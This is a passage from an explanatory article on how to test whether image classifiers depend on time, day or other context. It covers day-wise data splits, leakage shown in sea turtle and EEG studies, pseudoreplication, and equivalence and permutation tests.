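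Published test sets can have the same fault. In a public collection of brain scans, the images without a tumour came from a different source than those with one. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) reports that a model given only non-anatomical features could still separate the two classes on the official test set, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 95.9%. The same method reached 99.2% in cross-validation on the training images of a chest X-ray collection, but only 49.6% on that collection's official test set. So a classifier that relied on such features would score well on the brain scan test set, but the chest X-ray test set could reveal the problem. Neither result shows that ordinary image classifiers rely on these features.

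*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) found a similar pattern in a collection of children's chest X-rays. Properties of the image files alone were almost enough to predict pneumonia within the training images but not in the official test set. A model trained to tell training images from test images ranked a random pair correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% after shuffling, so the official test set was not a random part of the same collection. The study could not identify the difference because the published data include too little information about how the hospital took and selected the images.

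Many developers never use a different test set. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) reviewed 30 studies of classifiers for photographs of waste. Twenty split their data image by image without grouping, and nine did not describe the split. Only one added a test set from a different day.

### What happens when both classes come from both sources

Dadrast and Usefi (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, deliberately created aliasing. They trained two networks on breast scans, taking every image with a tumour from one collection (Duke) and every image without a tumour from another (fastMRI). On a third collection, from several other medical centres, the networks classified 50.5% and 52.7% of the images correctly and output "tumour" for nearly every image. After Dadrast and Usefi added images from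 the other source to each class and retrained the networks in the same way, accuracy on the third collection rose to 84.6% and 88.8%.

This is strong evidence that the composition of the training data caused the failure, but the source of the images may not be the whole explanation. The images without a tumour came from women without cancer in the aliased training set, but were healthy parts of scans from cancer patients in the third collection. The networks saw images of that second kind only after the mixing, which may account for some of the improvement. Dadrast and Usefi also do not report how well the networks scored on held-out images from the aliased set, so the size of the drop is unknown.

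Their mixed data show why overall accuracy can mislead even after the aliasing is gone. The test images held out from the mixed set include 4,355 with a tumour and 664 without from Duke, and 918 with a tumour and 1,661 without from fastMRI. A rule that output "tumour" for every Duke image and "no tumour" for every fastMRI image would be right for 6,016 of the 7,598, or 79%. It would score 100% on Duke images with a tumour and fastMRI images without one, but 0% in the other two cells.

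Some errors in the crossed cells may have nothing to do with the weather. With only two classes, any mistake on a photograph of a tank in sunshine matches the output that the weather would suggest, even if the classifier missed the tank because it was behind a tree. Comparing the error rates on sunny and cloudy tank photographs gives some idea of how many mistakes are due to the weather. This is easier with more classes, because random mistakes would be spread over all the wrong classes. The tester can then measure the share of crossed images that get the class that went with their context in training. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow verbal instructions, similarly counted how often a robot attempted the task that had gone with an irrelevant visual cue in training instead of the task in the instruction.

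### Weekday or date

If the developers of the pedestrian detector test it for a whole week, they have seven values of the weekday. But each weekday occurs on only one date, so the effect of the weekday is aliased with the effect of everything else that happened on that date. Suppose the hit rate is 95% on six days and 88% on Tuesday. Tuesday is market day, and the stalls may hide people from the camera. It also rained that Tuesday. If w is the effect of Tuesdays in general and d the effect of that particular date, the test gives

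w + d = −7 percentage points,

and nothing in the week's data shows how to divide the 7 points between them. Blaming the market amounts to assuming that d is small, as engineers do when they alias two effects on purpose.

A week in which the hit rate hardly changes is more informative. If the weekday had a large effect, the effects of the individual dates would have to cancel it out day after day, which is unlikely to happen by chance. So a steady week is some evidence against a large weekday effect, though only for that season and street. A second week gives every weekday a second date. If the hit rate falls again on a dry Tuesday, the market becomes a much better explanation than the rain.

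The effect of the hour is also hard to isolate. At eight in the evening, it may be light throughout a week in June but dark in December. A one-week test can't separate the time on the clock from the height of the sun, so a detector that does well at eight in June may fail at eight in December. Weather can also depend on the hour, as with morning fog and afternoon thunderstorms. In a laboratory, different people may take the pictures at different hours. If the morning technician focuses the microscope slightly differently from the afternoon technician, a difference between morning and afternoon images could be due to the light or to the technician.

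Extra weeks of testing separate the weekday from the date, but they can't separate the hour from the technician while the rota stays the same, because the same two combinations recur. To separate those, someone has to swap the shifts. If the rota is permanent, the developers may only care whether the results differ between morning and afternoon, but if it could change, they need to know why they differ. Where the clocks change in spring and autumn, the change provides a small natural experiment, because the light at any given clock time shifts by an hour overnight while the staff keep to the same schedule.

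### Three objections

Using more images from the same Monday cannot show whether the hit rate differs on Saturday. With a million Monday images containing a pedestrian, treated as independent, a hit rate of 95% has a standard error of about √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000,000), or 0.02 percentage points. That is a very precise estimate of Monday's hit rate, but the test still includes no Saturday images. Large tests do tend to include more variety, which helps. If clouds passed over during the day, for example, the images provide some evidence about the effect of clouds. But more images of the same scene in the same light do not add variety.

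In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study a related problem in training. Given data from several "environments", which could be days, they examine when an algorithm can find the features whose relation to the label stays the same in all of them. They prove that this can be impossible, even with unlimited data, if the misleading features do not vary between environments. Their theory also predicts that a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. The proofs concern learning in a simplified linear model, not testing a finished classifier, but the obstacle is the same lack of variation. Testing on three days with different weather may therefore well be more useful than testing on ten sunny Mondays.

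Images from many days also lose much of their value if nobody records their dates. *ZIN* (2022) proves that two different processes can produce exactly the same mixture of inputs and labels, so the mixture alone cannot show which process produced it. In one of its examples, a digit's shape is the reliable cue and its colour is misleading, while in the other the reverse is true. Knowing which environment each image came from can resolve the ambiguity, so developers should keep the dates.

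A classifier that receives only pixels can still depend on the weekday, because people's routines leave visible marks, such as commuter traffic and market stalls. If the pathologists in the student project had photographed healthy tissue on Mondays and diseased tissue on Thursdays, the direction of the light would have marked the weekday. The weekday may well leave no trace in some settings, such as a sealed inspection booth with fixed lighting and a random mix of parts. In that case, the booth is the reason to expect independence, and checking that it works as intended requires images from more than one day.

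A developer could also inspect the code and inputs instead of running the test. This is a good way to rule out a timestamp, but not a visual cue, because a network that uses shadows can have the same code as one that uses pedestrians. Only the weights differ, and they are long lists of unlabeled numbers. Saliency maps can help, and Dietterich's group used them to find the bubbles. A map made from Monday's images might reveal reliance on a lit shop window, but it can't show how the detector responds to something that wasn't there on Monday.

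In a few cases, such as Kanal and Randall's Laplacian, a mathematical proof shows that a certain change makes no difference. But such a proof covers only a precisely defined change to the pixels, and the difference between a Monday and a Saturday has no such definition.

### Whether any number of days is enough

The most serious objection is that this argument would imply that no finite test can support a claim of independence. If a test on Monday is no evidence of how the classifier behaves on Saturday, then by the same reasoning, tests on a hundred days are no evidence of how it behaves on the next day.

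The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a general form of this problem in 1955, using the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they imply different colours for every emerald that nobody has seen yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the lesson usually drawn is that learning from experience requires a distinction between properties that we may project from observed cases to new ones and properties that we may not. Similarly, no number of test days could contradict the hypothesis that the detector uses the object on every day tested so far and the weather on every other day.

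One reply relies on how the tester chooses the days. Neth argues in *Random Emeralds* that random sampling makes "all emeralds are grue" very improbable before anyone looks. Suppose we will observe 20 emeralds in random order, and the hypothesis is that the first five will be green and the other 15 blue. Even if we knew that exactly five were green, there would be 15,504 equally likely ways to arrange them, and only one would fit the hypothesis. Its probability is therefore at most 1 in 15,504. For ten emeralds, five of them green, the limit is 1 in 252. "All emeralds are green" has no such limit because it does not depend on the order.

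The same reasoning applies to days. If a detector works on only five days out of 20 and the developers pick five test days at random, the chance of picking exactly those five is 1 in 15,504. If the detector passes on all five test days, the grue-like hypothesis that it works only on those days is therefore hard to believe, but this doesn't prove that it works every day. If it fails on just one of the 20 days, five random test days will miss that day 75% of the time. Random sampling can therefore give an upper bound on the share of bad days, and testing more days lowers that bound but never brings it to zero.

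Even a test on a single day gives a little evidence if the developers choose the day at random. A detector that works on one day in 20 would pass such a test only 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for "uses the object only on days like this one" is still 1, but if such days are rare, the developers were unlikely to draw one. If such days make up half the year, a detector that fails on the other half would pass half the time. In practice, developers rarely choose the test day at random. They often test on the day they took the training images, or on a dry day when they felt like going out to take pictures. Neth's argument fails in such cases. His example is a search in which green emeralds lie closer to the surface, so people tend to find them first.

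We cannot randomly sample days from next year, so claims about the future need another kind of support. Sober argues that past observations show what will probably happen next only when combined with an assumption about the process behind them. For example, we expect emeralds to have the same colour because we think they have the same physical structure. We know part of the process for a classifier. Unless someone changes its weights, it can switch from using the object to using the weather only if something in its input changes. It is therefore hard to believe that a classifier uses the object until 1 January and the weather afterwards, unless there is a visible change on that date, such as a new camera.

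A detector could plausibly work only in dry weather, because wet streets create reflections and its training set included few rainy days. Testing it on a hundred days drawn at random from the dry days of the year would put no bound on how often it fails in the rain.

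## Testing on unseen days, and how many days are needed

A classifier that relies on traces of particular days should do worse on days outside its training set. To check this, developers can keep all images from some days out of training, then compare the accuracy on those held-out days with the accuracy from an ordinary random split. Such comparisons have shown that some published accuracies were far too high. For estimating accuracy on future days, holding out more days helps much more than taking more images on each day.

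### Splitting by day

The developers assign each date, rather than each image, to training, validation or testing, and all images from that date go into the same set. They use the validation images to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The validation set needs its own days too, because if it shares days with the training set, the settings that score best may be the ones that make the classifier best at recognising the day.

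When developers can set aside only a few days of images for testing, they can use leave-one-day-out cross-validation, in which each day in turn serves as the test set. With twenty days of images, they train twenty classifiers and test each one on the day left out of its training. The results measure the performance of the training method rather than that of the one classifier the developers will finally use.

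Some projects split their data by a unit smaller than the day. In *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021), each camera took two pictures whenever an animal triggered it, and the researchers kept both on the same side of the split. This stops a classifier from scoring well by memorising near-copies. But other pictures from the same day, with the same light and weather, can still end up on both sides.

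The held-out unit should last at least as long as the trace the developers are worried about. Dietterich's bubbles changed from day to day, so whole days would have been enough. If a laboratory resets its lamps every Monday, the unit should be the week. For cameras that photograph animals at night, it is better to count a "day" from noon to noon, because a split at midnight can put the same fox in both the training and test sets.

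The held-out dates also have to be the same for every class. *MoveBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting the movements of wild animals, uses the same split time for all the animals in an overlapping area, so that a model cannot use what it has memorised about an animal's neighbours. The equivalent mistake with photographs would be to hold out Tuesday for cats and Wednesday for dogs. The training set would then contain Tuesday's dogs, and a classifier that had learned Tuesday's traces would tend to output "dog" for Tuesday's cats, so it would do worse than on a completely new day.

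Developers also have to choose whether to split the days at a cut-off date, training on earlier days and testing on later ones, or to alternate training and test days. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained on images from even days and tested on images from odd ones. They had found that a single cut-off made the test harder because the vegetation and the mix of species changed with the seasons. Alternating dates avoid this, and since a week has an odd number of days, they also put every weekday in both the training and test sets. But an odd day usually has much the same weather as the even days next to it, so a classifier that relies on the state of the grass might still pass the test. A cut-off date is closer to how people use classifiers, since they train them on past images and run them on later ones.

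### Sea turtles

The most detailed comparison of the two kinds of split uses a task where each class is an individual animal. *SeaTurtleID2022* (Adam, Čermák and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,729 underwater photographs of 438 loggerhead turtles, taken in a Greek bay between 2010 and 2022. A diver takes several pictures of a turtle within minutes, against the same seabed and in the same light. A random split puts some of these pictures in the training set and others in the test set.

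The researchers trained the same type of network on two splits. In the time-aware split, about 80% of the days went to training and validation and the rest to testing. For the random split, they shuffled each turtle's photographs between the sets, keeping the number in each set the same. They also repeated the test with parts of the picture hidden or cropped:

| What the network received | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, time-aware split |
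|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 59.4% | 17.1% |
| Background only | 45.1% | 3.9% |
| Turtle only, background hidden | 59.5% | 14.3% |
| Close crop of the head | 87.2% | 69.2% |

The background-only row is the best evidence that a network can raise its score on the random split by recognizing the occasion. With the turtle hidden, the network still named the right animal for 45.1% of the photographs, which it could hardly have done unless the training set contained other pictures from the same encounter.

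Overfitting to the background is only part of the problem. Adam and colleagues give it as the explanation and support this with heatmaps, but hiding the background didn't shrink the gap, which was 45 points with the turtle alone and 42 with the whole photograph (third row). Traces of the day are also visible on the turtle, in the colour of the light on its shell or the angle from which the diver approached. The photographer also changed cameras in 2014 and added a flash in 2018.

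The head crops explain why the whole photographs did so badly. The scales on a loggerhead's head form a unique pattern that stays the same for life, so they can identify a turtle years later. But the network received each picture shrunk to 224 × 224 pixels. An average head measures 635 × 554 pixels in a photograph of 5,269 × 3,564, so shrinking leaves it about 27 pixels wide and 35 high. The scales must be barely visible at that size, which makes other cues more useful, as with the half-hidden tank.

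The supplement to *SeaTurtleID2022* (2024) reports the same comparison for five networks trained in a different way. Their accuracies were 25 to 37 percentage points lower on the time-aware split. The random split also exaggerated EfficientNet-B0's lead over ResNeXt-50, which was 13 points on the random split (76.5% against 63.4%) but only about one point on the time-aware split (39.9% against 38.6%). A developer who used the random split to choose between them would be selecting mostly for the ability to recognise encounters.

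The size of the drop varies a lot between collections. In the same supplement, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 2.1% for giraffes and zebras, from 12.1% to 7.8% for beluga whales, and from 98.9% to 91.1% for the faces of 34 macaques. So no standard correction can turn a random-split accuracy into an unseen-day accuracy.

All 270 turtles that the photographers met at least twice appear in the test set, which suggests that the researchers divided each turtle's dates separately. If so, the test used unseen encounters but not necessarily unseen days, since a date could supply training pictures of one turtle and test pictures of another. A network that recognised the date might then choose the wrong turtle, so the drop may be somewhat larger than it would be on entirely new days. A second split, with 2010–2018 for training and 2020–2022 for testing, avoids this problem, but 51 of its 151 test turtles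 were new, and a classifier limited to the turtles in its training set cannot name them.

Many collections have no dates. *WildlifeReID-10k* (Adam, Čermák and colleagues, 2025) combines 37 collections of animal photographs, most without timestamps, and estimates the encounters from the images. It computes an embedding for each image with DINOv2, a pretrained network, and links two pictures of the same animal if their embeddings are similar enough. Each linked group counts as one encounter and goes into the training set, so the test set contains only pictures without a near-copy.

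They checked this method on 45,637 images that had dates. With one similarity threshold for all collections, it found 5,601 duplicates, of which 685 had a different date from the rest of their group. With a threshold chosen by eye for each collection, it found 8,206 duplicates, of which 464 had a different date. The method is useful for removing near-copies, but it is a poor substitute for dates when images might share a subtle trace, because two insects photographed in the same batch of alcohol might look different and still share a pattern of bubbles.

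### Camera traps

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* includes a test on unseen days, but its main result is about unseen places. Beery and colleagues used pictures from 20 motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a network to recognise 15 classes of animals on 13,553 images, taken on even days at ten of the cameras. The network misclassified 19.06% of the images taken on odd days at the same cameras, and 41.04% of the images from nine cameras not used in training.

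The 22-point difference is the effect of a new location. The experiment does not measure the effect of a new day, because it does not include a random split at the ten training cameras for comparison. It shows why a tester should keep the place fixed when studying the day. If the developers of the pedestrian detector train it at one crossing in May and test it at another in June, a fall in accuracy could easily be due to the new street. Researchers still use the collection to study changes of place, for example in *WildIng* (2026), which tests wildlife classifiers on images from African and American cameras.

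### Pictures and brain recordings

A dispute over brain recordings led to an even clearer experiment on what a random split can hide. Spampinato and colleagues showed six people 2,000 pictures from 40 classes while recording their EEG, the electrical activity at the scalp. They trained a classifier to identify a picture's class from the half-second of EEG recorded while the person looked at it, and reported 82.9% accuracy, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

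All 50 pictures of a class had appeared one after another in a single block of about 25 seconds. The random split put recordings from every block in both the training set and the test set. A person's EEG drifts slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as drowsiness, so recordings from the same block resemble one another whatever the person is looking at.

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reran the published code and got 93.7% accuracy. They still got 92.9% when the classifier received only one millisecond of the signal from a random moment, which is hard to explain if it was following the brain's response to an object. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, accuracy fell to about chance. That drop alone does not show that the classifier depended on the block, because the test changed the person as well as the block, and brains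 differ.

Li and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their next experiment. They recorded one new volunteer looking at the same 2,000 pictures in random order, still in 40 blocks of 50. With the correct labels, five types of classifier all performed at about chance. They then gave every recording in a block the same arbitrary label, regardless of which pictures the volunteer had seen, and accuracy rose to as much as 100%. Since the new labels had nothing to do with the pictures, the classifiers must have been recognising the block.

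When Li and colleagues filtered out the slow drifts, the best result with arbitrary block labels fell to 47.7%, still about 19 times chance. Developers who correct for average brightness could likewise remove one trace of the day and leave others in place.

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), the criticised group replied that the blocks mattered much less. In its own recordings with block labels, the inflation was under 10%, compared with about 50% in the work of Li and colleagues. The equipment or the way each group ran its sessions may explain the difference. But a small inflation in new recordings does not show that the original accuracy was sound.

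Li's group returned to the problem in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), where they also discussed another team's attempted remedy. That team had recorded two sessions with each person, one for training and one for testing, but had again shown the classes in blocks. Li's group objected that an EEG signal in effect "encodes a clock". If a class comes at the same point in both sessions, a classifier can identify it from the time since the start, even though the test session is entirely new.

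Testing on held-out days has the same limitation. It shows whether a classifier relies on traces specific to a date, but not whether it relies on cues that recur from day to day, such as the morning light in a laboratory that always photographs beetles in the morning and flies in the afternoon.

### What a drop does not show

A drop in accuracy on new days may mean only that the new days are harder. For example, fog hides pedestrians from any detector. A turtle's colouring and scratches also change over the years, though its head scales do not. In the supplement to *SeaTurtleID2022*, the network correctly matched 53.5% of same-side pictures of a turtle taken on the same day but only 2.5% of those taken more than a year apart. Shared surroundings in the same-day pictures and changes in the turtles over time could both contribute to that fall.

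Developers can separate the explanations by keeping the test images fixed and changing the training set. They train classifier A on a set that includes other images from the test days, and classifier B on a set of the same size with no images from those days. Suppose accuracy was 95% with a random split, and on the same foggy test images A gets 83% and B gets 80%. Then 12 points of the 15-point drop are due to the fog, and the other 3 are due to B's training set having no images from the test days.

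Even those 3 points need not indicate a shortcut, because classifier A may have learned from the extra images what a pedestrian looks like in fog, as it should. Repeating the test with the pedestrians hidden, as Adam and colleagues did with the turtles, helps to distinguish this from a shortcut. A detector that still identifies which pictures had contained a pedestrian must be using something else.

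Developers who find that the date carries information can also use it explicitly. *Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling* (2024) describes a system that recognises the turtle from the animal itself and uses the capture date separately, as a prior probability. This improved on earlier results for the same turtles. Keeping the two separate lets a user see how much each contributed and drop the date when it no longer helps.

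### Counting days instead of images

A test on held-out days can still give far too much confidence if the tester counts every image as independent evidence. Ecologists call this error pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment was not repeated or the repetitions were not statistically independent. He examined 176 field experiments and found it in 27% of them, and in 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

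*Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine* (Hurlbert, 1993) lists three common forms of pseudoreplication, and each can occur when testing a pedestrian detector. An example of simple pseudoreplication is testing the detector on 5,000 pedestrians one Monday and 5,000 one Sunday, finding hit rates of 95% and 93%, and concluding that it is worse at weekends. A standard test that treats the images as independent gives a p-value far below 0.001, but this is evidence only that those two dates differ, and two Mondays might differ just as much.

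An example of temporal pseudoreplication is photographing the same person once a second as they wait at the crossing, then counting the photos as sixty different pedestrians. In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the tester has images from 20 days but pools them and ignores the dates. This last mistake is the easiest to fix, because the tester only has to include the dates in the analysis.

Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of randomisation, statistical independence and hypothesis testing. He has a point if he means that no single unit of analysis is correct for every question. Someone who only wants to know how often the detector was right on one Monday can treat that Monday's images as the sample. But a claim about Mondays in general needs a sample of Mondays, and if results vary between days, a standard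 error that ignores that variation will be too small.

How much too small depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variation in results that lies between days rather than within them. Count each correct output as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and let σ² be the variance of these results. Two results from the same day then have a covariance of ρσ². The average of m results from one day has the variance

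(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of images by it gives the number of independent images, each from a different randomly chosen day, that would estimate the accuracy equally well.

For ρ = 0.05 and 1,000 images from one day, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, so the images are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. If the 1,000 images come from 20 days, with 50 from each, the design effect is 3.45 and they are equivalent to about 290. Images from a single day can never be equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent images, which is 20 here. The first 100 images from a day are equivalent to about 17, so it makes sense to stop early and take more on another day.

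At an average accuracy of 90%, even a correlation of 0.05 means the true accuracy varies between days with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 6.7 percentage points, which would be quite ordinary for an outdoor camera.

Estimating ρ requires images from at least two days, because it depends on the variation between days. If ρ were 0, 1,000 images from one day would provide as much information as 1,000 independent images, but if ρ were 0.2, they would provide only as much as about five.

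With several days, the tester can estimate ρ by comparing the spread of the daily accuracies with the spread that chance would produce. For example, suppose a classifier is tested on 50 images a day for 20 days, and its daily accuracies have a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 6 points. If every day were equally hard, chance alone would give a standard deviation of about √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 points. Variances add, so real differences between days contribute a standard deviation of about √(6² − 4.2²), or 4.3 points, and ρ is about 0.043² / 0.09, or 0.02.

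Researchers who evaluate language models have recently adopted the same methods. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, notes that many tests ask several questions about the same passage of text, so the results within a passage are related. He recommends clustered standard errors, which add the product of the deviations from the mean for every pair of results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, implements such methods.

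The method works equally well with days in place of passages, provided there are enough days. With a single day, the least informative design, Miller's formula gives a standard error of almost zero because the deviations from that day's average cancel out. Clustered standard errors also tend to be too small when there are only a few groups. In that case, a simple alternative is to calculate one accuracy per day and treat those figures as the data.

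### How many days are enough

If each day has enough images that noise within the day hardly matters, the 95% interval for the average accuracy over n randomly chosen days is

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the daily accuracies and t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier allows for the fact that the tester has to estimate s from the same few days. It is 12.7 for two days, 2.45 for seven and 2.05 for 30.

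A good average can hide a few terrible days, so it is worth asking a separate question about the worst ones. The tester decides in advance what counts as failure, such as a hit rate below 85%. If a share q of all days are failing days, the chance that n random days include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the share of failing days after a test without failures:

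1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The table gives both results, using a standard deviation of 5 points between days for the intervals.

| Days tested | 95% interval for average accuracy | Upper bound on share of failing days, if none failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be calculated | 95% |
| 2 | ±45 points | 78% |
| 7 | ±4.6 points | 35% |
| 30 | ±1.9 points | 9.5% |
| 59 | ±1.3 points | just under 5% |

The interval for two days is so wide because the tester must estimate how much days vary from a single difference, and two days could easily be alike by luck. If the standard deviation of 5 points were known from earlier tests, two days would give about ±7 points, so records from similar cameras are valuable. The formula also assumes that daily accuracies are roughly normally distributed. For a good detector they may not be, because accuracy on a given day can be far below 95% but at most 5 points above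 it.

A week is long enough to estimate the average reasonably well but too short to learn much about rare failures. After seven good days, a third of all days could still be bad. For larger numbers of good days, n, with no failures, the upper bound on the share of bad days is close to 3/n, so halving it takes twice as many days. If one of the 59 days fails, the upper bound rises from just under 5% to 7.8%, and getting it back to 5% takes 93 days in total, with no second failure.

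The bound also assumes that the tester can tell whether a day failed. With 50 pedestrians a day, a detector whose true hit rate that day is 80% will reach 85% about one time in five. With 200 pedestrians, this happens only about one time in 20. So 50 a day may be plenty for estimating the average, but a tester who wants to judge each day separately needs more.

### Showing that a difference is small

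Finding no statistically significant difference between weekdays and weekends does not show that the detector is independent of the day of the week, although testers often draw that conclusion. For instance, accuracy over four weeks of testing might average 3 points higher on weekdays than on weekends, with a standard deviation of 4 points between the weekly differences. The 95% interval for the true difference then runs from about −3.4 to +9.4 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but accuracy could still be 9 points lower on weekends.

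A significance test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only if the evidence against it is strong. Collecting less data makes such evidence less likely, so a careless test can easily seem to show that the classifier doesn't depend on the time or day. An equivalence test assumes instead that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to rule that out.

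The tester first chooses the margin, based on what difference would matter in use. For a margin of 2 points, the usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one of the hypothesis that the difference is +2 or more and one of the hypothesis that it is −2 or less. The detector passes only if the tester can reject both hypotheses, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2 points.

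With weekly differences that have a standard deviation of 4 points, and an observed average difference of exactly zero, the detector passes if

t × 4/√n < 2,

where t is now the one-sided 5% multiplier for n weeks. For 12 weeks, the left side is 1.796 × 4/√12 = 2.07, which is too large. For 13 weeks it is 1.782 × 4/√13 = 1.98. So the test takes at least 13 weeks, even with a perfect result.

But even a detector that treats all days alike is unlikely to get a perfect result. The test needs 22 weeks if the observed average difference is half a point, and 46 weeks if it is one point. A tester who wants about an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero should plan for about 36 weeks. Accepting a margin of 4 points would cut this to about 10 weeks, but the detector might then miss 4 more pedestrians in every 100 at weekends.

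Comparing each weekend with the weekdays just before it reduces the number of weeks the test needs. Both have similar weather and daylight, so a hard week lowers both accuracies, and much of that effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In Miller's rule for comparing two models on the same questions, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. If weekday and weekend accuracies each have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.68, their difference has a standard deviation of 4 points. If they were uncorrelated, it would be 7.1 points, and the minimum would rise from 13 weeks to 36.

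The tester should run the equivalence test separately on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, since changes in the two can cancel out and leave the accuracy unchanged. The classifier has to pass both tests. This is a stricter requirement, but it doesn't call for a multiple-testing correction, because one lucky pass is not enough.

Thirteen consecutive weeks also cover only one season, and neighbouring weeks tend to resemble each other, just as images from one day do. Drawing the 13 weeks at random from a whole year takes no more images but requires waiting until the year is over.

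## Testing with images already collected

Developers who have kept the outputs, labels and timestamps of earlier images can test for a dependence on the hour or the day without taking new photographs. They can compare outputs across days within each class, measure how well the context alone predicts the label, build a test set in which context and label are uncorrelated, and run a formal test of whether output and context are independent given the label. All these methods need images of each class in each context, so they do not work on aliased data such as the tank photographs.

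### Comparing outputs within each class

Suppose the pedestrian detector ran for a week, and the developers scored it on 200 pedestrian images from each day. These were its hit rates:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 90% | 91% |

The average is 94.6% on weekdays and 90.5% at the weekend, a gap of 4.1 points. The tester can use a permutation test to see how easily such a gap could arise if weekends were no different from other days. This involves moving the two weekend tags to every other pair of days and counting how many assignments give a gap at least as large as the real one. The tags have to move between whole days, not single images, because images from the same day share the same weather.

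Seven days form 7 × 6/2 = 21 pairs. No other pair gives a gap as large as 4.1 points in either direction, so the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. That is the smallest p-value a single week can produce, and a change in one day's hit rate can raise it considerably. If the hit rate on Thursday had been 89% instead of 93%, the weekend gap would still be 3.3 points, but five of the 21 pairs would give a gap at least that large, and the p-value would be 0.24.

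Two weeks have four weekend days among 14, so there are 14!/(4! × 10!) = 1,001 ways to assign the weekend tags to days, and the p-value can be as small as 1/1,001. A single day allows only one assignment. If one of the two weeks was foggy, it is better to move the tags only within each week. That leaves 21 × 21 = 441 assignments and prevents the difference in fog between the weeks from affecting the comparison.

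The shuffle assumes that the days would be interchangeable if weekends had no effect. Hit rates are noisier on days with fewer pedestrians, so the developers should use the same number of pedestrian images from each day. Saturday and Sunday are also adjacent, so a two-day storm can look like a weekend effect. It is more cautious to rotate the seven tags around the week than to shuffle them freely, because rotation mostly keeps the weekend tags on adjacent days. One week then allows only seven assignments, but two weeks rotated separately allow 49.

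The developers should repeat the test on images without pedestrians to check the false-alarm rate. Two tests give two chances of a false positive, so each needs a stricter significance threshold, such as 2.5% instead of 5%. Data from a single week cannot meet that threshold.

The hour is easier to test than the weekday because every day includes both noon and evening. The tester can swap the noon and evening tags separately on each day, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible assignments for one week. If the hit rate is lower in the evening on all seven days, only the actual assignment and the one with every tag swapped give a gap that large, so the p-value is 2/128, or about 0.016.

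### Predicting the label from the context alone

To find out how much a classifier could gain from the context, developers can train a model to predict the label from the timestamp and other records, without the image. They usually compare this model with the classifier by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for "yes" varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the object scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

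In the earlier example, pedestrians appeared in 60% of weekday images and 20% of weekend images. With equal numbers of both, 75% of the pedestrian images come from weekdays, but only a third of the empty ones do. Suppose a rule gives all weekday images the same score and all weekend images a lower one. A pedestrian image outranks an empty one if the first is from a weekday and the second from a weekend, which has a probability of 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. The two tie with probability 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 2/3 = 0.42. The AUC is 0.5 + 0.42/2 = 0.71, even though the rule ignores the pictures. A detector with an AUC of 0.72 on these images may have learned little about pedestrians. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 must use more than whether an image is from a weekday or a weekend, though it might still rely on signs of the weekday when a shape is blurred.

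Wang, Zhang and Oberst calculated such a baseline from hospital records in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025). They trained text models on discharge summaries from patients' earlier hospital stays to predict the labels of later X-rays. The text models' AUC was 0.745 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.712 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), compared with 0.92 and 0.879 for a network that received the X-rays.

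The position of a slice in a brain scan can play the same role as the hour in a photograph. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, evaluated methods that mark abnormal areas in MRI scans, and they note that any method that tracks how much brain a slice contains gets credit for it when whole slices are scored. One model's maps had their axes in the wrong order, so its marks fell in the wrong places. The error lowered its AUC for individual points in the brain from 0.873 to 0.583 but hardly changed its AUC for whole slices. A good score for slices therefore doesn't show that a method has located the tumour.

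The date is worth including in the baseline whenever researchers collect images of one class before those of another. If they recruit patients first and healthy volunteers later, sensor wear or a software update in between can become a cue for the disease. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of an imaging method that combines light and ultrasound, warns of this risk even when researchers use a single device.

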